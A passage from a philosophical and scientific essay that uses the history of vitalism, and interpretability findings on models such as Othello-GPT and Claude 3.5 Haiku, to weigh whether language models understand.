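The critic supports step 3 with an experiment. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so it should produce light, but the room stays pitch black.

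Maxwell could reply that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A magnet that goes up and down once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while our eyes respond to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. But the critic would say that speed is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything light requires under Maxwell's theory. Maxwell could also insist that the room is full of very feeble light. This would be true, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at it. The Churchlands think he could only have answered that the critic assumes in step 3 what needs to be proved, that the dark room shows nothing about light either way, and that physicists would have to settle the question by research.

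The Churchlands recommend the same answer to Searle. People have often been unable to imagine how one thing could consist of another. The Churchlands mention Bishop Berkeley, who could not see how sound could be waves in the air, and people in the twentieth century who could not see how any arrangement of lifeless matter could be alive. This is a little unfair to Driesch, who had a detailed argument, though his argument also depended on which explanations he could think of.

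The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They were skeptical of programs that follow explicit rules because such programs were, for example, very slow at recognizing objects and had trouble finding the relevant piece of knowledge in a large store. They expected more from neural networks, which work more like brains. They calculated that a proper version of Searle's gym, with one person for each neuron and each connection in a brain, would need the population of over 10,000 earths. They thought that if someone did assemble it, we should assume by default that it would think. So they rejected the in-principle argument against machines and were performance skeptics about programs that follow explicit rules.

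Searle replied that the analogy fails because physicists explain light by its causes, while symbols in the abstract have no physical causal powers. Functionalists can again point to the pattern of causes in a running machine.

The luminous room analogy has a more serious limitation. Maxwell had evidence that light is electromagnetic, because the wave speed he calculated from electrical measurements was close to the measured speed of light. Nobody in 1990 had comparable evidence that computation produces meaning. The Churchlands' analogy removes one reason to be sure that computation can't produce meaning, without giving any reason to think it does.

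### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the study of consciousness into "easy" problems and a "hard" one. The easy problems are about how the brain does things, such as telling objects apart, combining information and reporting on its own states. They may take a century to solve, but we know what a solution would look like. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience.

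Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), answered by imagining a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that the hard problem is life itself. The vitalist argues that we can imagine something that did all of these things but "wasn't, you know, alive". Dennett thinks we can only tell the vitalist, patiently, that they have not imagined what they think they have, because being alive is not something extra on top of growth, self-repair and so on. He expects people to reach the same conclusion about consciousness once they can explain everything it does.

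He also argued for this directly by listing what impressed him about his own consciousness, including his delight and dismay, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and how a vivid memory of a loved one's death could move him to tears. He said that these are all things he does or is disposed to do, and that if we subtract them, all that remains is some people's odd conviction that there is something more.

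Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997) that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because real vitalists had a different worry. They asked, "How could a mere physical system perform these complex functions?" They did not ask why life accompanied those functions. Once biologists explain how an organism reproduces, adapts and maintains itself, nothing about its being alive is left to explain. According to Chalmers, experience is different because it is one of the things we set out to explain, rather than something we infer to explain something else.

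Dennett had partly conceded the historical point. He wrote that vitalism "at least had a project", because vitalists wanted to explain reproduction, metabolism and other things that anyone could describe without mentioning a vital force. Blumenbach and Driesch both wanted to explain such things.

Chalmers treated analogies with heat and light the same way. Physicists explained how heat expands metal and starts fires, and they left the feeling of warmth for a future theory of consciousness. If someone insisted that light also had a "luminescence", separate from what it does and how it looks, Chalmers would say we have no good reason to believe in it. The same distinction shows the mistake made by the critic in the luminous room. When he says the room is pitch black, he is reporting what people can see, which depends on their eyes as well as on the light.

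Chalmers objected that Dennett's list seemed to leave out the most obvious items, such as how an emotion feels and what it is like to see. He also used Gregg Rosenberg's example of colour against the argument from subtraction. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be impossible without the functions and still involve more than them.

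This seems a fair reply to the subtraction argument, though it doesn't prove that experience involves more than functions. The analogy with life can't prove the opposite, because it works only if consciousness, like life, consists entirely of functions, which is what Dennett and Chalmers disagree about.

### Were there real vitalists like Dennett's?

Chalmers claimed more than he needed to when he wrote that there never was a distinct hard problem of life, "even for vitalists". Garrett (2006) disagreed in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, arguing that Dennett's analogy has merit.

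The best place to look for a real version of Dennett's vitalist is the seventeenth century, well before Blumenbach and Driesch. *Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* (2015) describes two groups of English vitalists. Henry More, Ralph Cudworth and Nehemiah Grew were dualists, while Francis Glisson, Margaret Cavendish and Anne Conway thought there was only one kind of substance, but all six held that life is essentially irreducible.

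Grew, known for his studies of plant anatomy, is the most interesting of them here, and he was the subject of an earlier article by Garrett (2003), *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew*. In a book of 1701, Grew argued that the parts of a watch are no more alive when properly assembled than when they lie in a heap. He also thought we could not bring an ear to life by adding nerves to it and a brain to the nerves, since that only adds one body to another. This sounds a lot like Dennett's vitalist, because Grew allows as much organization as we like and still finds no life in it.

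But "irreducible" can also mean that no mechanism could do what living things do. That was Driesch's view, and it fits Chalmers's account. An ear that is connected to a brain but not alive seems to lack something mainly because we suppose that it hears nothing. Grew may therefore have been pointing to the experience of sound, and Chalmers explicitly set consciousness aside when he said that only life's functions needed explaining. So "never" was probably too strong, but the vitalists who come closest to Dennett's may have been worrying about the hard problem of consciousness under another name, and biologists did not solve that problem.

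### Searle's use of the same history

Searle also cited the defeat of vitalism to support his own position. *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?* (LaPorte 2008) quotes him from a 1984 book and a recorded 1996 lecture. Searle recalled that many people had thought no mechanical account of life was possible, and said that we can now hardly recover what puzzled them. He thought the puzzle disappeared because "we got a much richer theory of the mechanisms". He expected neuroscientists to remove the mystery of consciousness in the same way, by finding out how firing neurons cause feelings.

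The Churchlands used the history of life against Searle, and Searle used it to support his view of the brain. Both could do so because the defeat of vitalism leaves open what kind of mechanism a mind needs. Biologists showed that physical processes are enough for life, but it doesn't follow that a different physical system running the right program would have a mind. Some processes that vitalists thought mechanism couldn't explain, such as fermentation, depend on particular substances. A computer simulation of zymase, the enzyme in Buchner's yeast juice, makes no alcohol. Others, such as self-copying, depend on organization, and von Neumann's method works both in DNA and on a grid of simulated cells. Anyone who uses the defeat of vitalism to defend the claim that language models understand has to argue that understanding depends on organization, as self-copying does, and not on particular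 substances.

LaPorte thinks the history doesn't support Searle's optimism about consciousness. If certain chemical reactions break food down into substances the body can absorb, digestion has taken place, and nobody who follows the chemistry can deny it. Pain seems different. LaPorte imagines a war victim in whom the neurons that normally fire during pain produce the taste of beer instead. We would have to revise our list of which feelings go with which neurons, but we wouldn't have to change any law about how neurons fire. Facts about neurons don't seem to settle facts about feelings the way chemistry settles whether digestion has taken place, and philosophers call this the explanatory gap.

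LaPorte then separates seven claims that people have called vitalism. Three of them were about what happens in organisms:

1. Only living tissue can make organic chemicals.
2. Only a vital factor can regulate development.
3. Forces that occur nowhere else maintain living tissue.

Scientists could show that these were wrong by making the chemicals and finding the mechanisms. The other four claims are different:

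4. Consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit.
5. So does free agency.
6. Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics.
7. Life is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from simpler properties but is in some way new.

No discovery about mechanisms has settled any of these. Philosophers and biologists still debate the last two, and some philosophers still defend the fourth and fifth. The vitalists who argued from consciousness, as L. R. Wheeler still did in 1939, were raising the same question that Searle hopes to answer. He therefore can't cite the defeat of vitalism as a precedent for explaining consciousness. LaPorte adds that vitalism looks more thoroughly defeated than it was because people stopped using the word for the parts that survived.

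This is a good argument, but it is not quite right about Driesch. LaPorte says the issue was only whether mechanical laws actually direct development, not how any such laws could. But Driesch argued that no machine, of any design, could be cut up at will and remain whole. Later biologists had to work out how this was possible before they could look for the particular mechanism. This doesn't help Searle, because Driesch's question was still about what an embryo does. It does matter for someone who says, for example, that no neural network could ever tell causes from correlations. Driesch also made a claim about what every possible mechanism can do, and he was wrong even though he had argued for it with great care.

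### Calling the skeptics vitalists

Agüera y Arcas (2025), the Google researcher who described von Neumann's machine, makes a broader argument against the skeptics in an essay published by the Long Now Foundation. He starts from Alan Turing's discovery that very different machines can carry out the same computation, and argues that living things work in a similar way. Our cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, by one process that uses oxygen and another that doesn't. The rest of the body can use ATP from either process in the same way, as long as it arrives and waste products don't build up. On this view, if intelligence is also a matter of function, a good enough imitation of it is intelligence.

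Agüera y Arcas lists three arguments that opponents of this view often use, and says all three imply "something mysterious and ineffable" at the core of our experience. The first is Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. The second is that only living things can be intelligent or conscious, and the third is Descartes's view that people have souls and machines don't.

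The charge of vitalism is fair to the argument from souls, and perhaps to Searle's unnamed causal powers, but not to most of the other arguments. A simulated storm lacks water, which is an ordinary physical substance. Jaeger and Seth may be wrong about what requires self-manufacture, but biologists can describe and study the process.

Agüera y Arcas has a better argument about recognition. If an animal walks through a forest and eats only the fruit, we would say that it recognizes fruit. Nobody believes in "fruit zombies", which pick out fruit just as reliably without recognizing it, because recognizing fruit consists in being able to pick it out. A robot with a list of coordinates could also collect only fruit, but it would fail if the fruit grew somewhere else. The argument seems right if we also require the ability to work in new forests.

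He then says that consciousness is likewise a function, the ability to model other minds, including their models of one's own mind, and concludes that current AI models are conscious. Chalmers would object, because almost everyone agrees that recognizing fruit is a function, but whether consciousness is one is the whole dispute. Understanding is more plausibly a function, and Agüera y Arcas writes in another essay, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". A skeptic who thinks that understanding requires experience, and that no test could detect experience, can accept this claim, because it covers only falsifiable senses of the word.

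Few writers seem to call skeptics about AI "vitalist". One who does is Bernstein (2025), in *The AI Mirror*, a review of a book by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that machines are not and will not become intelligent. Bernstein says he more or less agreed in 2024. By December 2025 he thought the position could be supported only "by adopting a vitalist position", which for him amounted to insisting on souls. As an example of what had changed, he says the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at thinking about food and cooking, including what to do with leftover roast beef.

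Good cooking advice should change the mind of someone who believed that a model couldn't reason about food. Bernstein seems to have been that kind of skeptic in 2024, since better models persuaded him. But he is too quick to conclude that anyone who remains unpersuaded must believe in souls. A skeptic could be wrong without being a vitalist. Bender and Koller, for example, would still ask what connected their octopus's word "beef" to beef, even if it had read every cookbook. Someone else might believe that thinking requires consciousness.

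### Function, experience or reference

Chalmers's reply to Dennett suggests a test for any comparison with vitalism. The comparison holds if what needs explaining is how a system performs some function, but it may not hold if something else needs explaining. Chalmers did not apply the test to understanding in this exchange, and the result depends on what we take understanding to be.

If understanding is a functional property, then we need to explain how a network can summarize a contract it has never seen, find the mistake in a proof, or say what would have happened if a bridge had been built of wood. These questions are like the ones that real vitalists asked about organisms, and answering them would explain understanding. A skeptic might set experience and reference aside, accept that a model has all the right abilities and internal workings, and still ask why *understanding* should accompany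 them. That skeptic would be very like Dennett's imaginary vitalist. Even Chalmers's arguments would not help this skeptic, because the extra understanding is like the extra "luminescence" that Chalmers saw no reason to believe in.

It follows only that we have to study today's language models to find out whether they understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann point out that, on a model-based account, this includes looking for satisfactory internal representations of the world. A skeptic who looked for them and didn't find them would have the kind of evidence vitalists never had.

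The case of life does not by itself answer a skeptic who thinks understanding requires experience. Dennett would say that experience will turn out to be a set of functions, as life did, and Chalmers would say that it won't. The skeptic makes the vitalists' mistake only if Dennett is right about experience.

This skeptic has to say more exactly how understanding depends on conscious experience. We say that a woman in a dreamless sleep understands French, although she is presumably experiencing nothing. The skeptic could reply that she has conscious experiences when she uses her French, or at least that she is able to have them. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that a person can understand a language for hours without any experience. If her ability to use French would be the same without the earlier or later experience, it is harder to say what that experience contributes.

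The third possibility is that understanding requires *reference*, a relation between a system's words and things in the world. Suppose a novelist invents a city and writes a detailed guide to it, and by coincidence a real city the novelist has never heard of has exactly the same streets, with the same names. A model trained on the guide could direct us around the real city perfectly, but its words would not be about that city, at least until someone started using the model there. Now suppose someone else wrote an identical guide by walking around the real city. A second model, trained on that guide, would have the same parameters and give the same directions, but its words plausibly would be about the real city.

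Neither Dennett's answer nor Chalmers's fits this case very well, because the difference is one of history, not of function or experience, as with the AI therapist's two Alexes. Biology has many such differences. An exact copy of a ewe would not be her lamb's mother, and explaining why doesn't require a vital force. But pointing to the models' performance doesn't answer a skeptic who asks whether their words refer to things. Defenders of the models have to show that the words have the right connections to those things.

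Philosophers disagree about which connections those are. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five standard positions. They differ over whether models have *inferential* meaning, which comes from how words and sentences relate to one another, or *referential* meaning, which connects words to things. They also differ over whether reference is due to causes inside or outside the system, and whether to treat a chatbot trained on people's feedback differently from a plain language model.

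If the causes are outside the system, the history of the training text might be enough to give its words meaning. If they are inside, we need to know what a system has to do, or be like, for its word "strawberry" to mean a strawberry. One answer is that the system must intend the word to mean that. But we can ask whether intending is a functional property or requires experience, which brings us back to one of the first two possibilities.

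### Chatbot Z

A thought experiment in *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) shows how much difference this makes. Z is a chatbot that runs on ordinary computer hardware, and anyone can inspect its code, training data and parameters. It does better than people on every existing language test and will do better on any future one, but it seems to have no subjective experience. The question is whether Z understands.

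Goldstein and Stanovsky think that a person's answer shows which of two definitions of understanding they hold. A system has *functional understanding* of a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It has *conscious understanding* if it does that and also has subjective experience. Z has functional understanding by definition. Today's chess programs have it too, because they outplay every human. Goldstein and Stanovsky point out that researchers treated chess as a test of machine understanding for nearly fifty years, then largely switched to Go, and moved on again when a program beat the best Go players.

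Some people will want to look inside Z before they answer, in case it uses shortcuts or an enormous table of memorized replies. Goldstein and Stanovsky respond that neither is possible. If Z relied on a misleading cue, it would fail some test that lacked the cue, as BERT did. And a finite machine can't store answers to an unlimited number of possible texts.

The point about tables is right in practice because the table would be too large. It would not have to be infinite, since people only type messages of limited length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. So Z must have some general method of producing answers. That should satisfy most people who define understanding by ability. Someone who holds a model-based account would still want to know what the method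 is, and could examine Z to find out.

People who think that understanding requires experience would say that Z doesn't understand, provided that it has no experience. Z is named after philosophical zombies, which are exact physical copies of people, and which philosophers simply stipulate to have no feelings. Goldstein and Stanovsky are more careful and say that Z "seemingly" has no experience. If someone built Z, we could read every line of its code without learning whether it had any. Some people would even take its success as evidence of consciousness, because they think that nothing could do so well without it. These people would presumably say that a real Z understands, though Goldstein and Stanovsky rightly count them among those who make consciousness a requirement for understanding.

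The two definitions leave out reference. Goldstein and Stanovsky write that anyone who says Z doesn't understand must think consciousness is required, since it is the only difference between zombies and humans. It is the only difference if the zombie is a physical copy of a person, but Z is a computer with no body, and it may never have had any contact with the things it talks about. They also quote Bender and her colleagues as evidence that consciousness underlies the debate about language models. In the quoted passage, Bender and her colleagues wrote that human speakers share common ground and intend to communicate. They didn't mention experience there, and the octopus argument was about the connection between words and the world. Bender could say that Z lacks understanding without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

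On this third view, we can't tell from the description of Z whether it understands. We would need to know whether its training text came from people who had dealt with the things they described, whether it has cameras or has learned from the results of its own actions, and which of these connections matter. We can't learn any of this from Z's perfect scores, but anyone could learn some of it by inspecting Z's training data.

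## What has been found inside language models

Anyone with a model-based account of understanding would want to look inside Chatbot Z before deciding whether it understands. Researchers in *interpretability* look inside real models to find out how they produce their outputs. These researchers have a large advantage over the embryologists who argued about Driesch's sea urchins, because they can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run the same input again.

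Biologists lost interest in vital forces largely because they found mechanisms that explained what the forces were supposed to explain. Similar discoveries could answer skeptics who think language models contain only word statistics, if the evidence is good enough. It is fairly easy to show that a model contains information about something. It is harder to show that the model uses the information, and harder still to show that it can do so in situations unlike those in its training.

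### A network that learned the Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so it takes some work to tell from a list of moves who holds a given square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each playable square was a token, and the network had to predict the next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To show that it had not simply memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and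 its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used *probes*. A probe is a small program trained to work out a fact from only the numbers inside the network, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the best probe's accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

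This shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A tree's shadow also contains information about the time, which the tree doesn't use. So Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the board, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in its training data.

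The probes that succeeded were fairly complicated. Simpler *linear* probes, which only multiply the internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

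These results count against the strongest reading of the octopus argument, which says that a system can learn nothing about the world from form alone. Othello-GPT was trained only on the form of the games, yet it came to represent the state of the board. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that nothing in its training distinguishes discs on a board from something else with the same structure. But Othello-GPT still learned a lot by learning that structure, and on a model-based account of understanding, the structure is what matters.

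### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT is tiny and was built for one game. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The individual units in the network are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million *features*, many of which are active for something people can recognize, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it". They traced how features affected one another for a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

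For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested that it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, rather than relying only on a memorized answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

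The model adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way. One set of features estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is somewhere near 92. Another set looks up only the last digits in a small memorized table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same estimate and table as before. They think the explanation is inaccurate because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

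A model can give a correct account of addition that has little to do with how it adds. This is a problem for the proposal in *Understanding Understanding* to test understanding by asking for explanations. But a wrong explanation doesn't show that the model can't add. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they stay upright. Researchers are still studying how well models can report on their own workings, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability, cites new work on the subject.

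The addition features were also active in texts that contain no sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The same feature helped to predict when an astronomical measurement would end, based on its starting minute and the usual length of such measurements.

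This mechanism is partly like LOOK-UP and partly like EQUATION, the two programs that predict how objects fall. It contains a memorized table, but the table has only single digits, and the model uses it wherever a text calls for addition. This is good evidence of a general ability inside a real language model.

It is unclear how much else in the model works like this. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to describe successful cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may work differently.

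### Good directions from a bad map

The Manhattan network that gave accurate directions without a coherent map comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They generated routes between the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides. They trained some networks on the shortest routes, some on routes that allowed for imaginary traffic, and some on random wandering. Those trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. A probe could also work out the current intersection from their internal numbers 91% of the time, so by the standards of the early Othello work, they seemed to have a map.

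Vafa and colleagues used an imaginary game to show why those standards are too low. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, will make legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. A better test is whether the network allows the same onward directions after two different routes to the same place, as it should if it has a map. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

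They then tried to draw the map implied by the second network's directions. The map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional mistakes would not explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map stayed close to the real one.

A bad map matters when something unexpected happens. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns to simulate detours. When 1% of turns were detours, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to about two-thirds, and at 10% it was below one in ten. But the network trained on random wandering still gave valid routes more than 90% of the time when half of its turns were detours, even though its implied map was the strange one with the flyovers.

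The type of training data mattered in Othello as well. On the same tests, a network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. This harder test therefore supports the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board, but only for the version trained on a wide variety of positions. Both results suggest that a network trained only on sensible behaviour can rely on shortcuts that work for that behaviour.

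Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. It scored 0.21 on this test, where a consistent solver would score 1. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do better.

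### Kepler without Newton

A network could have a good internal model for one task and still fail to use it for another. To test for this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

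F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to many things besides orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were nearly perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already represented something like Newton's law. The force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. None made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

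Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network further to write out the whole board, its boards contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves. This is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that a network uses information about the board to predict moves, because Vafa and colleagues asked a different question, which was what a network draws on when it learns a new task from a few examples.

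*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) explained much of the earlier network's failure with orbits. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had to learn the order of the tokens from the data and only partly succeeded. Without a reliable measure of how far apart two things were, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

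Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for two kinds of quantity. The table gives the probes' accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
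| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network learned Kepler's model when given a long record of a planet's positions, and Newton's when given only two positions, which are enough to determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The network that learned Kepler's model also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the less explanatory model.

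Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is not enough for scientific understanding. That seems right for understanding why planets move as they do. But their results count just as much against concluding from the 2025 study that networks trained on prediction can't find physical laws, since a few changes to the design were enough for them to do so. Anyone who drew that conclusion would have repeated the vitalists' inference that a mechanism is impossible because none is known.

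The people who restricted the network to two positions already knew Newton's law, so the restriction was a large hint. They also knew which quantities to probe for. Probes show that the network contains the force, but not that it uses the force to make its predictions.

### Indicators of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer a way to judge what such findings show about understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp its connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

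*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, has a feature that becomes active when the model receives the Golden Gate Bridge's name, a description or photograph of it, or a text about it in another language. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

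*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. The main example given is Othello-GPT, because the facts it represents change with every move.

*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. The best example is a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, the way we add hours on a clock. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

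Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175 degrees, and 71 is about 226 degrees. It combined the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The sum is about 401 degrees, the same direction as 41 degrees, which is the angle for 13, so the network needed no separate rule for subtracting 113. It did the calculation at several frequencies at once, which helped it distinguish the right answer from nearby numbers. So this network began as LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION, but only when training also penalized large parameters, which discourages memorizing.

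Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that an expert could find jet streams in a climate simulation's numbers, but the simulation does not understand jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form, that its internal directions for neighbouring squares are close together, and that it uses the stored board to predict moves. The point about neighbouring squares is the weakest, because they did not test whether the network uses that arrangement, and Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it in an untrained network.

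The point about use is much stronger, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because altering a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. A defender of model-based accounts might do better to accept that a climate simulation has a little understanding of the weather, just as EQUATION has a little understanding of falling objects. That sounds odd mainly because we usually expect something that understands to have other abilities.

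Beckmann and Queloz stress that crude and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in the same model, and they don't claim that models understand as people do. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, instead of whether language models in general understand. A skeptic who thinks that understanding requires experience can accept all this, since none of the three kinds of understanding they describe includes experience.

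### "It is just prediction"

Some skeptics think we don't need to look inside a language model because we already know it only predicts the next token. The writer Cal Newport, for example, said that ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote Newport as an example of the "Just an X" fallacy, which is to conclude that because something is an X, it is nothing more than an X. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it is also a great painting. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner likewise argued in 2024 that describing a system's low-level process does not rule out a higher-level one.

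Keller and Eisenmann use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps show where the inference fails. Marr said that to understand a system like the brain, we need to know what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry it out. "It predicts the next token" describes the problem, but the procedure could be counting which words tend to follow which, or it could involve keeping track of a board.

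Language models' computation could even involve planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The model ended the line with "rabbit", and changing these features changed which word was likely to end it. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Although the model produces one token at a time, a word planned for much later can influence the words before it.

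A skeptic could make a stronger claim, that prediction from word statistics fully explains what language models do, so we don't need to suppose that they understand anything. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that the argument begs the question. If what models do includes understanding questions, a full explanation of it would explain that understanding too. To conclude that models don't understand, the skeptic has to assume that what they do doesn't include understanding, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

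Their first answer is good, but the second is too quick. The skeptic can describe a model's output neutrally, as certain words in a certain order, and ask what best explains it, as Durt and colleagues do. That is a fair question, and the experiments help answer it. After Li and colleagues altered one square inside Othello-GPT, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is hard to explain without mentioning the board.

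The skeptic might also say that biologists dropped entelechy because lower-level explanations made it unnecessary. But entelechy was supposed to be something extra that acted on the chemistry, which fermentation was not. When Buchner traced fermentation to an enzyme, nobody concluded that yeast was only doing chemistry and did not really ferment sugar. If understanding is a functional property, then, like fermentation, it can be explained by a mechanism and still be real.

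None of this shows that any model understands. The smears on van Gogh's palette were pigment in oil, just as his paintings were, but that didn't make them paintings. Cappelen and Dever believe that models do understand, based on ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They think interpretability can't reveal a model's mental states. A skeptic is unlikely to accept their observations as a starting point, so it seems better to look for evidence that both sides can use.

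### Is it the right mechanism?

A skeptic can still reply that finding a mechanism does not show that it is the one that understanding requires. Vafa's studies strongly support this reply. As he told the Harvard Gazette, the Manhattan network was in effect "reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". It had a mechanism for giving directions, and a probe found the current intersection in it, but the mechanism was a patchwork of rules.

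Researchers have also described several ways that language models add numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a "Clock" method, much like the small network that added on a circle. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead.

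To see why that isn't enough, suppose that a model writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right. To get the first digit, it has to know whether the tens will carry. It looks one digit ahead and finds that 4 + 5 is 9, which carries only if the last digits do. They do, because 7 + 5 is 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that looks one digit ahead can't know this when it writes the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues found that the method works fairly well for two numbers and fails for longer sums, where carrying is more complicated. A model that adds this way has a real mechanism, and the mechanism is wrong. (These studies may not conflict, since different models may add differently and each study may have found only part of the process.)

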